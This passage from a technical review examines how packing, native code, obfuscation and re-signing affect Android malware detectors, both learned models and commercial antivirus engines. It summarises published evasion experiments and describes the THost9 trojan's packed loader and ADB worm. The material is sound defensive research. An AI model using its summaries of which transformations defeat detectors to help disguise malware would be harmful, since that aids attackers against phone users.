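The loader can be tiny compared with the code it replaces. A slide from Duan and colleagues' conference talk illustrates packing with "4.1MB to 1KB", presumably the size of the readable code before and after. The loader is also hard to analyse. All six packers that Duan and colleagues examined obfuscated their own DEX and native code, and their native libraries decrypted themselves only at run time.

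Commercial packers are still easy to recognise because the names of their activities and libraries stay much the same between versions. An extractor can also detect when an app declares activities whose classes are missing from its DEX code, or requests permissions that no visible code uses. Packed banking apps show these signs too, so a detector can use them to tell that an app is packed but not whether the hidden code is malicious.

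### What packers add to an app

Packers can change the manifest that survives packing. Duan and colleagues wrote five simple test apps, had them packed and compared the results with the originals. Tencent's packer added six permission requests, including READ_PHONE_STATE. By analysing the recovered code, they found that the packer's code collected the phone's device identifier, subscriber identifier and network hardware address, and sent them to Tencent's server over an unencrypted connection. They asked Tencent about this and got no reply. Qihoo's packer added a service that other apps could misuse to replace files inside the packed app, a flaw that Qihoo acknowledged.

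Dong, Liu and colleagues looked for such additions more systematically. They compared 20 apps with 196 packed versions from seven commercial services, dating from 2017, 2020 and 2022. Their tool, PackDiff, is a modified Android system that logs a running app's API calls, system calls and components. Packers cannot easily detect the logging because it is part of the operating system. A script operated each app for five minutes, and PackDiff compared the logs of the original and packed versions.

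The 2020 and 2022 versions of Baidu's packer added seven permissions, including READ_PHONE_STATE, internet access and permission to detect when the phone has restarted. Baidu's 2017 and 2020 versions, Qihoo's 2017 version and Bangcle's 2022 version added components to the manifest. The packers' unnecessary behaviour became less common over the years, and by 2022 only Baidu's still collected sensitive data without the developer's knowledge. But researchers take their training data from archives that still contain old packed apps.

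These additions can make a harmless app look suspicious to a detector. READ_PHONE_STATE was one of Drebin's five strongest features for the FakeInstaller family, with an average weight of 0.50. A game whose packer adds this permission would have that weight added to its score, even if its developer changed nothing. The added code may even do something that a detector should treat as suspicious, such as sending a device identifier to a remote server, without the developer having asked for it.

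### Why a packed game can look like a packed trojan

A linear detector shows the problem most clearly. Let m be the part of an app's feature vector that comes from the manifest and c the part that comes from the code, with weights w_m and w_c. The score is

f = w_m·m + w_c·c + b

and the detector flags the app if f is zero or more. Suppose a packer hides all the original code and puts the same loader in every app. The code features then have the same values, c_P, in all of them, and the score becomes

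f = w_m·m + k, where k = w_c·c_P + b.

The constant k is the same for every app from that packer, so it can push all of them towards a malicious or a benign verdict, but the detector can tell them apart only by their manifests.

In this example, the weights are invented and b is −3. The trojan's manifest features add up to 1.9 and its code features to 1.6. For the game, the sums are 0.5 and 0.3.

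| Code features | Trojan's score | Game's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 0.5 | −2.2 | Both verdicts correct |
| Loader worth 0.4 | −0.7 | −2.1 | Trojan missed |
| Loader worth 1.5 | 0.4 | −1.0 | Both verdicts correct |
| Loader worth 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | Game wrongly flagged |

Before packing, the two apps' scores differ by 2.7. After packing, they always differ by 1.4, which is the difference between the two manifests. The loader's weight is set in training. If most packed apps in the training set are malicious, the loader will probably get a high weight, and the detector will tend to flag packed games.

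More complex models have the same problem. A call-graph detector gets the loader's graph, and a detector that converts DEX code to an image gets an image of the loader. If two apps from the same packer also have matching manifests, and the detector uses no other features, any model will classify them the same way. Real packed apps are slightly less uniform, because packers come in different versions and may vary their loaders between builds, but this variation does not indicate whether the original app is malicious.

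In Molina-Coronado and colleagues' tests on unpacked apps, the classifier that used only the permissions in the manifest detected 86.7% of the malware and wrongly flagged 15.6% of the benign apps. At those rates, in a store with 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign apps, it would catch 867 malicious apps and raise 1,404 false alarms, so only 38% of its alarms would be correct. The manifest's component names and intent filters would provide further evidence, but permissions that a packer adds would make malicious and benign apps harder to tell apart.

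Drebin did much better in the DexGuard experiment by Demontis and colleagues, which included class encryption but left the manifest almost intact. This is probably the closest published result to a test of packing, but it does not show how many benign apps Drebin would flag if their developers had also used DexGuard. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) reports a similar effect for Windows programs, where static models still seemed able to detect malware packed with common packers, perhaps because these packers leave parts of the file untouched.

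### Commercial and custom packers in malware

The comparison between the game and the trojan assumes that both went through the same packer, which is realistic for commercial packers. Duan and colleagues submitted five malicious apps to five online packing services, and three services packed one or two of them. Dong, Liu and colleagues later tried 15 older malware samples on five services. Two services packed all 15 without a warning, another packed 13, and the other two refused them all.

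Many malware authors use their own packers instead of commercial ones. Duan and colleagues ran 93,910 malware samples from 2010 to 2015 in an emulator with DroidUnpack, a tool that detects when an app writes code into memory and then executes it. This lets it detect a packer even if the product is unknown. It found this behaviour in 13,052 samples (13.9%). Of these, 70% used a packer other than the six commercial products for which Duan and colleagues had signatures. Bangcle, the most common commercial packer, accounted for 17%.

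These results don't necessarily conflict with the APKiD survey, in which four Chinese packers accounted for 81% of packed malware, because that percentage leaves out the custom packers that DroidUnpack was designed to find. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their figure may be too high, because it counts every commercial packer outside their list as custom. Their test may also include malware that loads an extra module at run time but leaves its main code readable, since a single round of unpacking was enough to count. But DroidUnpack misses samples that stay inactive in an emulator, so the figure could also be too low.

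If only criminals use a particular custom packer, its loader code is good evidence of malice, and a learned detector that has seen earlier samples can recognise later ones without access to the hidden code. The detector may fail when the packer's developers rewrite the loader. A commercial packer's loader changes much less, but it is weak evidence because many honest developers use it.

THost9, a remote-access trojan that gives an attacker control over the infected phone, is a recent example of malware with a concealed loader. *THost9 Android RAT Pairs Packed Loader With ADB Worm* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises an analysis that Dark Atlas published in September 2026. The executable code was in an asset file, protected only by a simple encoding and ordinary compression. The loader restored and loaded it at run time. The second stage could execute commands, transfer files and download further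 modules. It also contained a worm that looked for other devices with an exposed Android Debug Bridge, a developer interface for controlling a device remotely.

An analyst could undo the weak encoding, but an extractor that processes only the DEX files and treats assets as opaque data would get the loader's code and the manifest, and none of the commands or the worm. The loader's own unusual behaviour, such as removing the app from the list of recent apps and showing an almost blank notification, could leave traces in its API calls.

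Dark Atlas recommends looking for the package name, the signing certificate and two private cache files. A static scanner can check the first two, but the cache files presumably appear only on an infected device. All of these identify known samples. The malware's developers could sign a new version with a different certificate for free, so having learned the old one would be of little use to a detector.

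### Direct tests of learned detectors

Very little direct evidence shows how learned detectors perform when both the malicious and the benign Android apps are packed. The main comparisons do not test this. Liu and colleagues removed every app in which they recognised a known packing tool, to extract features reliably. They note that most earlier studies also concentrated on unpacked apps. They expect packing to make feature extraction fail more often and to reduce detection, but leave measuring this to future work.

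Excluding packed apps makes detectors easier to compare but limits where the results apply. In *To Unpack or Not to Unpack*, nearly half of 7,913 apps from Chinese stores used a packing service. A detector for such a store would have to classify packed apps too, and a high F-score on unpacked apps gives little indication of how well it would do that.

High scores on collections that contain packed malware can also be misleading. When Daoudi and colleagues tested Drebin on malware from 2019, most of the samples had the family label Jiagu, which is the name of a packer. If few of the benign apps were packed with Jiagu, Drebin could have achieved much of its high score by recognising the packer. Only a test that included many benign apps packed with Jiagu would show whether Drebin could distinguish them from malware packed the same way.

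Practical obstacles probably help explain why researchers have not run such tests. Chinese packing services often require a mainland phone number and proof of identity, which is why Duan and colleagues left Baidu's packer out of their detailed analysis. Another service, Naga, accepted only apps that users had developed themselves, so Dong, Liu and colleagues obtained just two packed apps from it. Some services also scan uploads for malware, so they pack only the malware their scanners miss, which may differ from malware in general.

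Packing can also break an app. Dong, Liu and colleagues had 100 apps tested on a range of phones and Android versions. All the originals passed, but some packed versions crashed, stopped responding or could not be installed, including a few made with the 2022 packers. A fair experiment would therefore have to confirm that the packed malware still runs. It would also need benign and malicious apps from the same packers, and at least one packer absent from the detector's training data.

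## What does a detector miss when code is native?

Unlike packed DEX code, native code can escape a static detector without being hidden. A native library is an ordinary file in the APK with a well-documented format, but most feature extractors process only the manifest and the DEX code.

### How Java code calls a native library

Java and native code call each other through the Java Native Interface (JNI). The developer declares a Java method with the keyword `native` and no body. When the app runs, it loads the native library, usually through `System.loadLibrary`, and Android matches the declaration to a function in the library.

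Ruggia, Possemato and colleagues explain in *The Dark Side of Native Code on Android* that Android normally matches a native method declared in Java to its library function by name. For example, the method `test` in the class `xx.yyy.Clazz` is matched to the function `Java_xx_yyy_Clazz_test`. The library can also give Android its own table of matches through the JNI function `RegisterNatives`, which allows its functions to have any names. Native code can also call Java methods by looking up the class and method by name and then invoking the method, much as reflection does within Java.

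*JuCify* (Samhi, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an example app that writes the phone's identity number (IMEI) to a log. An extractor that processes only DEX code would get the following from it.

| Step | Location of the code | What the extractor records |
|---|---|---|
| Get Android's telephony service | DEX file | Call to getSystemService |
| Call the app's own method nativeGetImei | DEX file | A method name and its parameter types, with no code |
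| Call Android's getImei | Native library | Nothing |
| Write the number to the log | DEX file | Call to Log.d |

The detector misses the most revealing call. Android checks permissions whichever language a call comes from, so the app still has to request permission to read the number, and a detector that uses the manifest keeps some evidence. But if native code opens a file or a network connection directly through the operating system, it makes no Android API call.

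In the same example, the library also calls a Java method that no Java code calls. A detector that uses a flat list of features can still extract that method's API calls, because the method's bytecode is in the DEX file. But a detector that builds a call graph from the app's entry points would treat the method as dead code and leave it out.

To measure how often this happens, Samhi and colleagues built a tool that merges the call graphs of the bytecode and the native code. Among 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious apps with native libraries, it found Java methods of this kind in 18 of the benign apps and 54 of the malicious ones. Where the tool changed the graph, it added only about 6% more methods on average. These counts are probably too low for malware, because in a separate test the tool missed calls whose method names were obfuscated. Even a few missing calls can matter a great deal, since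 the methods that malware called from native code included getDeviceId and getSubscriberId, which identify the phone and its SIM card.

Other code formats create the same gap. *AndroWasm* (Soi, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) shows that Android apps can also run code in WebAssembly, a binary format designed for web browsers, and that common analysis tools do not inspect it.

### How common is native code?

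Samhi and colleagues also looked for native libraries in 2,641,194 benign apps, which no VirusTotal engine flagged, and 174,342 malicious apps, which at least ten engines flagged. They found at least one library in 44% of the benign apps and 73% of the malicious ones. Because an app can contain a library it never uses, they also checked whether the DEX code declared a native method.

| Year | Benign, with a library | Malicious, with a library | Benign, with a native method | Malicious, with a native method |
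|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 34.9% | 72.8% | 34.2% | 70.7% |
| 2016 | 36.7% | 73.6% | 36.6% | 70.8% |
| 2017 | 51.7% | 57.7% | 51.6% | 56.4% |
| 2018 | 62.8% | 77.3% | 60.5% | 73.6% |
| 2019 | 63.3% | 92.0% | 62.9% | 85.0% |
| 2020 | 57.1% | 69.9% | 56.6% | 42.9% |

Samhi and colleagues conclude that malware uses more native code in every year. Their figures for native methods in 2020 contradict this, although they had only 638 malicious apps from that year.

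In other counts, the share of apps in general that contain native code ranges from 37% to 86%, depending partly on how popular the apps are. *Going Native* (Afonso, Bianchi and colleagues, 2016) found native code in 446,562 of 1,208,476 apps, or 37%. *A Risk Estimation Study of Native Code Vulnerabilities in Android Applications* (2024) reports 40% for a collection of more than 100,000 apps. Ruggia and colleagues found it in 57% of 27,665 of the most downloaded free apps on Google Play, and *DroidNative* (2016) cites 86% for the most popular apps. Ruggia and colleagues treat the difference between the earlier 37% and their 57% as a sign of growth, but some of it probably comes from their choice of popular apps.

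Developers have ordinary reasons to use native code, such as making games faster and reusing existing C and C++ libraries. App frameworks such as Unity, Flutter and Xamarin include their own native code, so a developer can ship a native library without writing any C. Commercial packers also add native loaders.

A native library is therefore weak evidence that an app is malicious. Suppose a store has 1,000 malicious apps and 9,000 benign ones, and a detector flags every app with a native library. At the overall rates of 73% for malicious apps and 44% for benign ones, it would flag 730 malicious and 3,960 benign apps. Only 16% of the flagged apps would be malicious, compared with 10% if it flagged apps at random.

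The library's name may not help a detector either. *Scaling Up* (2025), a study of malware detection in sandboxes, found that every sample from the revmob malware family loaded a library named "game". It acknowledges that its method may have missed changes inside that library.

### Do malicious apps use native code differently?

How an app uses native code is better evidence that it is malicious than whether it contains any. Ruggia and colleagues compared how native code was used in 97,829 malicious apps from 2010 to 2021 and 15,647 popular benign apps, all of which contained it.

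In the benign apps, the main DEX code could reach 91% of the native functions, and 94% of those ran only after a user action such as tapping a button. In malware, the share of reachable functions fell from 81% in 2012–2013 to 21% in 2020–2021. Ruggia and colleagues infer that the rest of the malware's native functions are called by Java code that the app loads at run time. Recent malware also tended to start native code as soon as the app opened.

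The contents of the libraries differed too. In 2020–2021, 87% of the malware used mprotect, a function that changes a memory region's access rights. Programs need it to execute code they have just unpacked. About 84% of the malware opened a system file that describes the app's own memory, compared with 10% of the benign apps.

Many of these traits are also typical of packers. Ruggia and colleagues found that malware loaded far more packing libraries, including Jiagu's, than benign apps did. Packing may therefore explain part of the measured difference between malicious and benign native code.

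### Features from native libraries and what they cost

An extractor can take several kinds of features from a library. Imported functions are the easiest to extract. A library has to list the functions it needs from other libraries so that Android can connect them, and a simple parser can read this list without analysing machine code. System calls are requests to the operating system's kernel, for example to open a file or start a process. Native code usually makes them through the standard C library, so most of them show up among the imports. RevealDroid, the detector presented in *Lightweight, Obfuscation-Resilient Detection and Family Identification of Android Malware* (Garcia, Hammad and Malek, 2016), uses features of this type.

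The list of imports can be incomplete, because a program can also look up a function by name while it runs. In Ruggia and colleagues' collection, more than 90% of recent malware did this, but so did about 55% of the benign apps.

Strings are also easy to extract. They can include file paths, server addresses and the names of Java methods that the native code calls. Encryption hides them, as it does in DEX code. Ruggia and colleagues' tool recovered more than 81% of the Java class and method names that benign libraries looked up, but at most 70% of those in malware since 2016.

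Control-flow graphs show the order in which the parts of a function can run. To build these or call graphs, the extractor has to disassemble the machine code, which takes longer. *Android-COCO* (Xu, 2021) took an average of 13 seconds per app to extract native call graphs. Ruggia and colleagues' tool, which also traces data between Java and native code, took 614 seconds per app on a machine with 64 processors, or about 140 apps a day if it analyzes one at a time.

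The most precise methods can fail to finish. Samhi and colleagues used symbolic execution, which works through a program's possible paths with symbols in place of actual input. The analysis exceeded a one-hour limit for 15 benign apps and 51 malicious ones. Ruggia and colleagues tried the same software on libraries from popular apps and abandoned it because it reached the limit so often. This may be because popular apps have larger libraries.

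Native code is harder still to analyse because it varies by processor. A developer has to compile a native library separately for each type of processor, and the same C function becomes different instructions on each, whereas DEX code is the same on every phone. Ruggia and colleagues translate all of these instructions into a common intermediate language before analysis. *DroidNative* uses Android's own compiler to turn an app's bytecode into machine code, so that it can analyse the whole app as native code.

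### Obfuscation at compile time

Most of the obfuscators covered so far rewrite a finished app. O-LLVM works earlier, while the compiler turns C or C++ into machine code. It can replace simple arithmetic with longer calculations that give the same result, add branches that the program never takes, and flatten a function's control flow.

A function with four blocks of code that run one after another has a control-flow graph with four nodes and three edges, in a straight line. Flattening adds a dispatcher, which gives the graph five nodes and seven edges: four from the dispatcher to the blocks, and three from the first three blocks back to the dispatcher. A four-block function with a branch or a loop can end up with almost the same star-shaped graph. Features based on the graph's shape therefore become much less useful, and the extra instructions also change opcode counts.

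Imported functions should survive much better. O-LLVM changes how a function computes its result, but the library still has to import mprotect by name. The call graph should mostly survive flattening too, because flattening rearranges code within each function. The basic version of O-LLVM leaves strings readable, though some tools derived from it encrypt them.

These predictions are based on how O-LLVM works, and the tests of native features described below do not check them. Xu tested a detector by changing the numbers that represented the bytecode graphs, but did not obfuscate any native code. Whether the predictions hold matters in practice because O-LLVM was one of the most common obfuscators in the malware that Blazquez and Tapiador surveyed.

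### Do native features improve detection?

Xu's *Android-COCO* provides the most direct comparison. It uses one neural network for graphs of the bytecode and another for call graphs of the native code, then combines their results. The full dataset had 35,113 malicious and 65,000 benign apps, with 30% held back for testing.

| Input | Accuracy | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytecode | 99.86% | 99.95% | 99.82% |
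| Native code | 96.66% | 99.06% | 93.78% |
| Both | 99.86% | 99.95% | 99.82% |

Adding native code made no difference. Xu's explanation is that the collection contained no apps with harmless bytecode and malicious native code, so the native network had no additional malware to detect.

The test also left very little room for improvement, because the bytecode network, at 99.86% accuracy, made only about 42 errors on roughly 30,000 test apps. The native network had poor training data. Xu used 1,191 libraries for ARM processors from one malware collection, and labelled every library from eight malware families as malicious. But Xu observed that most apps with malicious native code contained several libraries, only one or two of them harmful, so many of the libraries labelled malicious were probably ordinary ones.

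Sun, Daoudi and colleagues (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Android Malware Detection*, finding that native code and metadata files can reveal malware that models trained only on bytecode miss. The extra files therefore contain useful information, but a second model can nearly always catch something the first one missed. Whether it is worth adding also depends on how many false alarms it produces.

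Ruggia and colleagues trained a random forest on 74 features related to native code, using equal numbers of benign and recent malicious apps. It detected 96.6% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1.0% of the benign apps. That is a strong result for a detector that doesn't use a general list of permissions or API calls, but they did not compare it with a bytecode detector on the same apps. Much of its accuracy also came from the Java code, since five features that describe how that code loads and reaches native code made up 55% of the total feature importance.

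The classifier's errors are consistent with it partly detecting packing. It wrongly flagged the same 81 benign apps in all 100 repetitions of the experiment. Nearly all of its false alarms were apps whose developers had protected their code with packing, obfuscation or integrity checks. The malware it missed included apps with all their malicious code in DEX files and only well-known, harmless native libraries.

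Newer detectors still make limited use of native code. *From Signals to Behaviors* (Song, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, which gives a large language model five kinds of information about an app and asks it to infer possible attacks from them. PRAXIS then looks for code that would carry out each attack. At the first stage, it takes only function names from native libraries, and developers can choose those names freely if they use RegisterNatives. Song and colleagues also designed a version without the function names, but it also omits permissions, components and intents, so it cannot isolate the contribution of native code.

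The way researchers label malware may hide some of the benefit of analyzing native code. Ruggia and colleagues built eight test apps that ran well-known, unobfuscated exploits in native code and submitted them to VirusTotal in August 2022. One engine flagged three of the apps. No engine flagged the other five, which were still undetected in November 2024. Xu labeled the benign apps and some of the malware by how many engines flagged each app. Malware that runs exploits in native code could therefore be among the apps labeled benign, so the failure to find any is only weak evidence that it is rare.

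## How do commercial antivirus engines respond to obfuscated and packed apps?

A commercial antivirus engine usually combines several detection methods. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three. Signatures match a file against known malware, for example through a hash (a short digest that changes completely if one byte changes) or a characteristic string. Static analysis ranges from hand-written patterns to machine learning. Dynamic analysis runs the app in a sandbox. Vendors disclose little about how they combine these methods, and an outsider usually sees only a verdict and a malware name.

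An engine may miss an obfuscated app because the app's hash has changed, a detection rule no longer matches or a classifier misclassifies it, so tests of these engines are only indirect evidence about learned detection. The tests still matter because researchers use the engines' verdicts to label the apps they train learned detectors on.

*Testing Android Malware Detectors Against Code Obfuscation* points out that any test soon becomes obsolete because vendors update their signatures often. It adds that antivirus apps on a phone have no more privileges than other apps. They cannot easily watch what other apps do, so they mostly scan APKs for static signatures.

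### Tests from 2012 to 2014

*ADAM* (Zheng, Lee and Lui, 2012) automatically altered 222 malware samples and submitted them to VirusTotal. It distinguished repackaging, such as re-signing an app or rebuilding it from the same code, from obfuscation of the code itself. Several later studies paid less attention to this distinction.

*DroidChameleon* (Rastogi, Chen and Jiang, 2013) tested ten antivirus apps from Google Play on six malware samples. The samples were all at least 16 months old, and every product detected them in their original form. For each product and sample, the team first re-signed and rebuilt the app, and changed its code only if the product still detected it. Every product eventually missed every sample, and evading detection never required combining more than two techniques.

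Rastogi and colleagues also inferred what each signature depended on from the point at which detection failed. They concluded that 90% of the signatures needed no bytecode analysis, because a scanner can read names and text constants directly from the DEX file. At least 43% used nothing from the code, only features such as file names, checksums and the manifest. One product no longer detected any of the six samples after the team replaced only the manifest.

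Only one of the ten products analysed bytecode. It apparently recorded the set of Android API calls in each method and flagged an app if enough of these sets matched known malware. Renaming does not affect such a signature, but call indirection does because it moves the calls into other methods. A learned detector that uses one list of API calls for the whole app would be less vulnerable to call indirection.

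The following year, in *Catch Me if You Can*, Rastogi, Chen and Jiang compared these results with their own tests from February 2012, which used ten products and six samples. Re-signing or rebuilding alone had defeated 45% of the signatures in 2012 (27 of 60 cases), but only 16% (about 10) a year later. Vendors had mostly switched to matching names and strings. Rastogi and colleagues warn that their findings are not statistical conclusions, which is fair given the six samples.

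Maiorca, Ariu and colleagues (2014), in *Stealth Attacks*, used a much larger collection, with more than 1,200 samples from Malgenome and 237 from another malware archive. They obfuscated the samples with DexGuard and installed 13 antivirus products, with signatures from February 2014, on real phones. They avoided VirusTotal because its engines were not built specifically for mobile apps.

Almost all the products detected nearly all the original samples, and more than half still did after renaming. Detection rates varied more between products after reflection. The median was about 90%, but a quarter of the products fell below 35%. String encryption gave a median about 30 percentage points lower than renaming did. When renaming, string encryption, reflection and class encryption were combined, no product detected more than about 35% of the malware.

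Much of the remaining detection came from files outside the DEX code. Of the ten malware families that the products still detected most often, nine carried extra files in the assets folder. When Maiorca and colleagues scanned these files separately, the products flagged them as malicious.

*Stealth Attacks* did not include apps that had only been re-signed, so some of the drop in detection could come from the new signatures. The effect must have been small for many products, though, because more than half of the products still detected almost all of the renamed apps, which also had new signatures.

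The team also repeated earlier tests on the six samples that Rastogi and colleagues had used, and concluded that evasion usually required more changes in 2014 than before. But they left out two products that simple changes still defeated, so the comparison probably overstates how much the industry had improved.

In another experiment in *Stealth Attacks*, Maiorca and colleagues tested for false alarms. They wrote a harmless app and produced many versions of it, each containing all the strings from one malware sample. The app never used these strings, so its behaviour did not change. The median product flagged about 80% of the versions and reported the name of the malware that the strings came from. Two products that analysed bytecode were unaffected. Signatures based on strings can therefore miss malware that hides its strings and flag harmless apps that contain strings from malware.

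### A test with benign apps

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on the Effects of Code Obfuscations*, Hammad, Garcia and Malek (2018) started with 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign apps. They used seven tools to apply 29 obfuscation techniques and combinations, which produced 73,362 obfuscated apps, and scanned them all with VirusTotal. The published results cover the 21 most popular antivirus products. The paper's "detection rate" is an F-score.

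The average F-score was 87% on the original apps and 67% on the obfuscated ones. The table gives the averages for individual changes.

| Change to the app | Average F-score of 21 products |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Re-signing only | 85% |
| Rebuilding from the same code | 72% |
| Reordering methods and fields | 76% |
| Control-flow changes | 68% |
| Renaming methods and fields | 67% |
| Junk code | 66% |
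| Reflection | 64% |
| String encryption | 63% |
| Renaming classes | 61% |
| Adding permissions or intent filters to the manifest | 60% |

Changes to the manifest lowered the average most, although they did not alter the code. Hammad and colleagues infer that the products depend heavily on the manifest. But editing a manifest also requires rebuilding the app, and rebuilding alone lowered the average to 72%, so perhaps only 12 of the 27 points lost are due to the new manifest entries. The comparison is rough because each tool failed on different apps.

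For reflection, the average of 64% combines two very different responses. By the paper's criteria, twelve of the 21 products were almost unaffected, and four of these improved, but the detection rates of five others fell to 23% or less. Hammad and colleagues conclude that heavy use of reflection makes an app look suspicious. One product detected nearly all the malware with added reflection, but also flagged 307 benign apps.

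That product's F-score was 88%. Given that score and the 1,487 apps in the reflection test, only about 300 to 400 of the apps can have been benign, so the product flagged most of the benign apps. A product that flagged every app would have had an F-score of about 86%, so a high score in this test is weak evidence that a product could still tell malware from harmless apps.

Combining techniques had little extra effect on average. Hammad and colleagues report an average of 61% both for single changes to the code and for combinations. But the seven single-technique figures in their table average 66%, so combinations may have lowered the average by about five more points. Individual combinations ranged from 41% to 77%.

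Many of the obfuscated apps did not work. The team tested 250 original apps and one obfuscated version of each from all seven tools, for a total of 1,750 obfuscated apps. Only 1,341 of these could be installed, and 1,069 ran with the same components and errors as the originals. The tool with the lowest average F-score, 51%, was a commercial obfuscator whose output never ran correctly in this test. Every app whose strings DroidChameleon had encrypted crashed because it lacked the function needed to decrypt them. Molina-Coronado and colleagues later used the same tool's string encryption, so their results may be affected too.

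The age of the apps mattered at least as much as obfuscation. The average F-score on unmodified apps fell from 87% for those dated 2012–2013 to 53% for those dated 2016–2017. It was 39% on obfuscated versions of the newer apps. The scores for unmodified apps are slightly inflated because Hammad and colleagues chose only benign apps that no engine on VirusTotal had flagged.

### The effect of re-signing

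Obfuscating a finished app changes the APK's hash and requires signing it again. Without the original developer's private key, the new signature uses a different certificate. An engine may then miss the app because it no longer recognises the file or its signer, even if the obfuscation leaves the engine's other evidence unchanged.

To measure this effect, Meng and colleagues collected 23,184 apps, including malware, grayware (mostly apps with aggressive advertising), apps from an industry whitelist and store apps that no engine had flagged. They used six kinds of transformation to produce about 179,000 altered apps, and obtained 971,000 reports from VirusTotal over a month. They discarded engines that did not support Android apps, which left 66.

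For the re-signing test, they rebuilt 22,502 apps without a certificate. They then signed one copy of each with a public certificate from the Android Open Source Project, which many developers use, and another with a new certificate of their own. The table shows the share of malicious verdicts that disappeared, counting each engine's verdict on each app separately.

| Version of the app | Verdicts lost at the first scan | Verdicts lost on rescanning |
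|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 31.4% | 15.4% |
| Public certificate | 25.4% | 12.8% |
| New certificate | 24.2% | 23.3% |

About a quarter of malicious verdicts therefore disappeared even though the app's instructions were the same. This confounds other studies. Suppose an engine flags 100 malicious apps in their original form, 75 after re-signing, and 60 after obfuscation, which includes re-signing. Compared with the originals, the loss is 40%, but obfuscation itself removed only 15 of the 75 detections that remained after re-signing, or 20%.

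This problem affects earlier studies to different degrees. Rastogi and colleagues tried re-signing and rebuilding apps before making any code changes. Hammad and colleagues measured the effects of both separately, but their headline drop from 87% to 67% does not subtract those effects. *Stealth Attacks* has no such baseline.

The result also seems to conflict with the two-point drop that Hammad and colleagues found for re-signing, but rebuilding may explain the difference. Meng and colleagues disassembled and reassembled every app, which can rearrange a DEX file without changing what it does. If benign apps caused no false alarms, an F-score of F corresponds to a detection rate of F/(2 − F). The averages in the 2018 study then correspond to detection rates of about 77% for the originals, 74% after re-signing and 56% after rebuilding. Rebuilding thus reduced detections by about 27% relative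 to the originals, close to the later figure. Much of what researchers call the re-signing effect is probably due to rebuilding.

For apps with no certificate or the public one, about half the loss in detection disappeared when the apps were rescanned. Vendors may have added the new files to their blacklists or improved their engines. A study that scans each app only once therefore partly measures how quickly vendors process new files. That delay still affects users who encounter a new variant on its first day.

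For apps with a new certificate, the loss of detections hardly faded. Some engines evidently base their verdicts partly on the certificate itself. For five of them, a new certificate removed 50% to 98% of malicious verdicts, while the public certificate removed at most 25%. Perhaps these engines had data on the public certificate from earlier malware but none on the new one.

Engines also varied widely around this average. Among those that recognised at least 2,000 malware samples, the average loss over the three versions ranged from 0.2% to 78.6%. Even the engines with the largest losses still detected most samples from a few well-known malware families, so they must have used more than hashes to detect those.

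Re-signing also caused false alarms. Once apps carried the public certificate, one engine flagged 89% of those it had previously passed, mostly under a label for debug keys. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* gives two conflicting figures, 93.9% and 20.1%, for the share of previously clean apps that gained at least one detection. The higher figure fits better with that engine's behaviour.

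### Which files do the engines use?

Meng and colleagues removed one kind of content at a time to find out which parts of an app the engines depend on. They emptied the app's Java and Kotlin methods, deleted its native code, or stripped permissions and similar settings from the manifest. They signed each altered app with a new certificate.

Among 32 engines that could identify at least half of the malware, removing the Java and Kotlin code eliminated 56.7% of malicious verdicts. Removing native code eliminated 25.2%, and removing the manifest settings eliminated 24.2%. A new certificate alone had already eliminated 24.2% across all engines, so deleting native code or manifest settings seems to have added almost nothing.

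The weak effect of the manifest is hard to reconcile with the 2018 results, in which extra manifest entries lowered the average F-score well below that of rebuilt apps. The 2018 experiment added entries, whereas the other removed settings but kept the names of the app's components. Engines may also have changed between the two experiments.

In a more detailed test with 150 widely detected malware samples, the team divided each app's code into groups of connected classes and scanned versions with only one group intact. About 20% of the groups accounted for roughly 70% of the detections, so the amount of code an obfuscator changes is a poor predictor of how many engines will miss the app. Drebin similarly depends on a small part of its feature set.

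### Packed apps

Meng and colleagues also ran 15,595 malicious and benign apps through one packer, which encrypted their DEX files. They published results for the ten engines that most often stopped flagging apps after packing and the ten that most often started flagging them. The table groups these engines by response and compares packing with the paper's re-signing baseline.

| Response to packing | Engines | Verdicts changed by packing | Verdicts changed by re-signing |
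|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped flagging malware, with little effect from re-signing | 6 | 90–99% | 2–17% |
| Stopped flagging malware, with a large effect from re-signing | 4 | 91–100% | 47–98% |
| Started flagging apps they had passed, mostly because of packing | 4 | 73–100% | 0–36% |
| Started flagging apps they had passed, but no more than after re-signing | 1 | 77% | 87% |
| Rarely started flagging apps they had passed | 5 | 0–9% | 0–8% |

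Packing appears to have hidden nearly everything that the six engines in the top row used to detect malware. The engines in the second row might have missed much of the malware even without packing, since re-signing had already removed between about half and nearly all of their verdicts.

The paper does not calculate these baselines consistently. For one engine in the top row, the packing comparison gives a re-signing loss of 6.6%, but the earlier results give 50% for apps with a new certificate. For another engine, the baseline is an average that includes apps with no certificate, which cannot be installed. The very large differences for most of the six engines are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain.

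At least ten engines lost about 90% or more of their malicious verdicts. Only five engines did the opposite and flagged large numbers of packed apps that they had passed before. The published list is ordered by frequency and ends at 0.4%, so the engines outside it hardly did this at all.

Many of the new labels described the protection rather than a malware family, using terms such as "Packed" or "PUA" (potentially unwanted application). An analyst can tell from such a label that the engine recognised a packer but did not identify what was inside. Counting the engines that flag an app loses this information, because VirusTotal records both kinds of label as malicious.

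Some engines could still identify particular malware inside packed apps. One recognised every packed sample of the BaseBridge family from a malicious file that the packer left unencrypted. Several others also found malicious files outside the DEX code. This agrees with the results on assets in *Stealth Attacks*, but it works only when the malware carries such a file.

### The two learned engines

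Meng and colleagues identify two of the engines as based on machine learning, which makes them the most relevant to learned detection. After packing, one lost 95.6% of its malicious verdicts, and the other flagged 77.3% of the apps it had previously passed. Meng and colleagues infer that the first engine relies mainly on code features and overlooks the manifest and resources.

The re-signing results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the new certificate changed the verdicts. A new certificate alone removed 94% of that engine's malicious verdicts, and almost any other change that involved re-signing had a similar effect. Deleting only manifest settings, for example, removed 95.8%, so packing can have added very little. The other engine flagged 86.9% of previously passed apps after they received a new certificate, a larger share than after packing.

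Both engines therefore seem to have reacted mainly to the certificate, so these results give almost no evidence about how a commercial learned model responds to packing itself. Relying on certificates is a risk for learned detectors in general, because a certificate can be an excellent feature in training if many samples come from the same signer, but useless once the signer changes.
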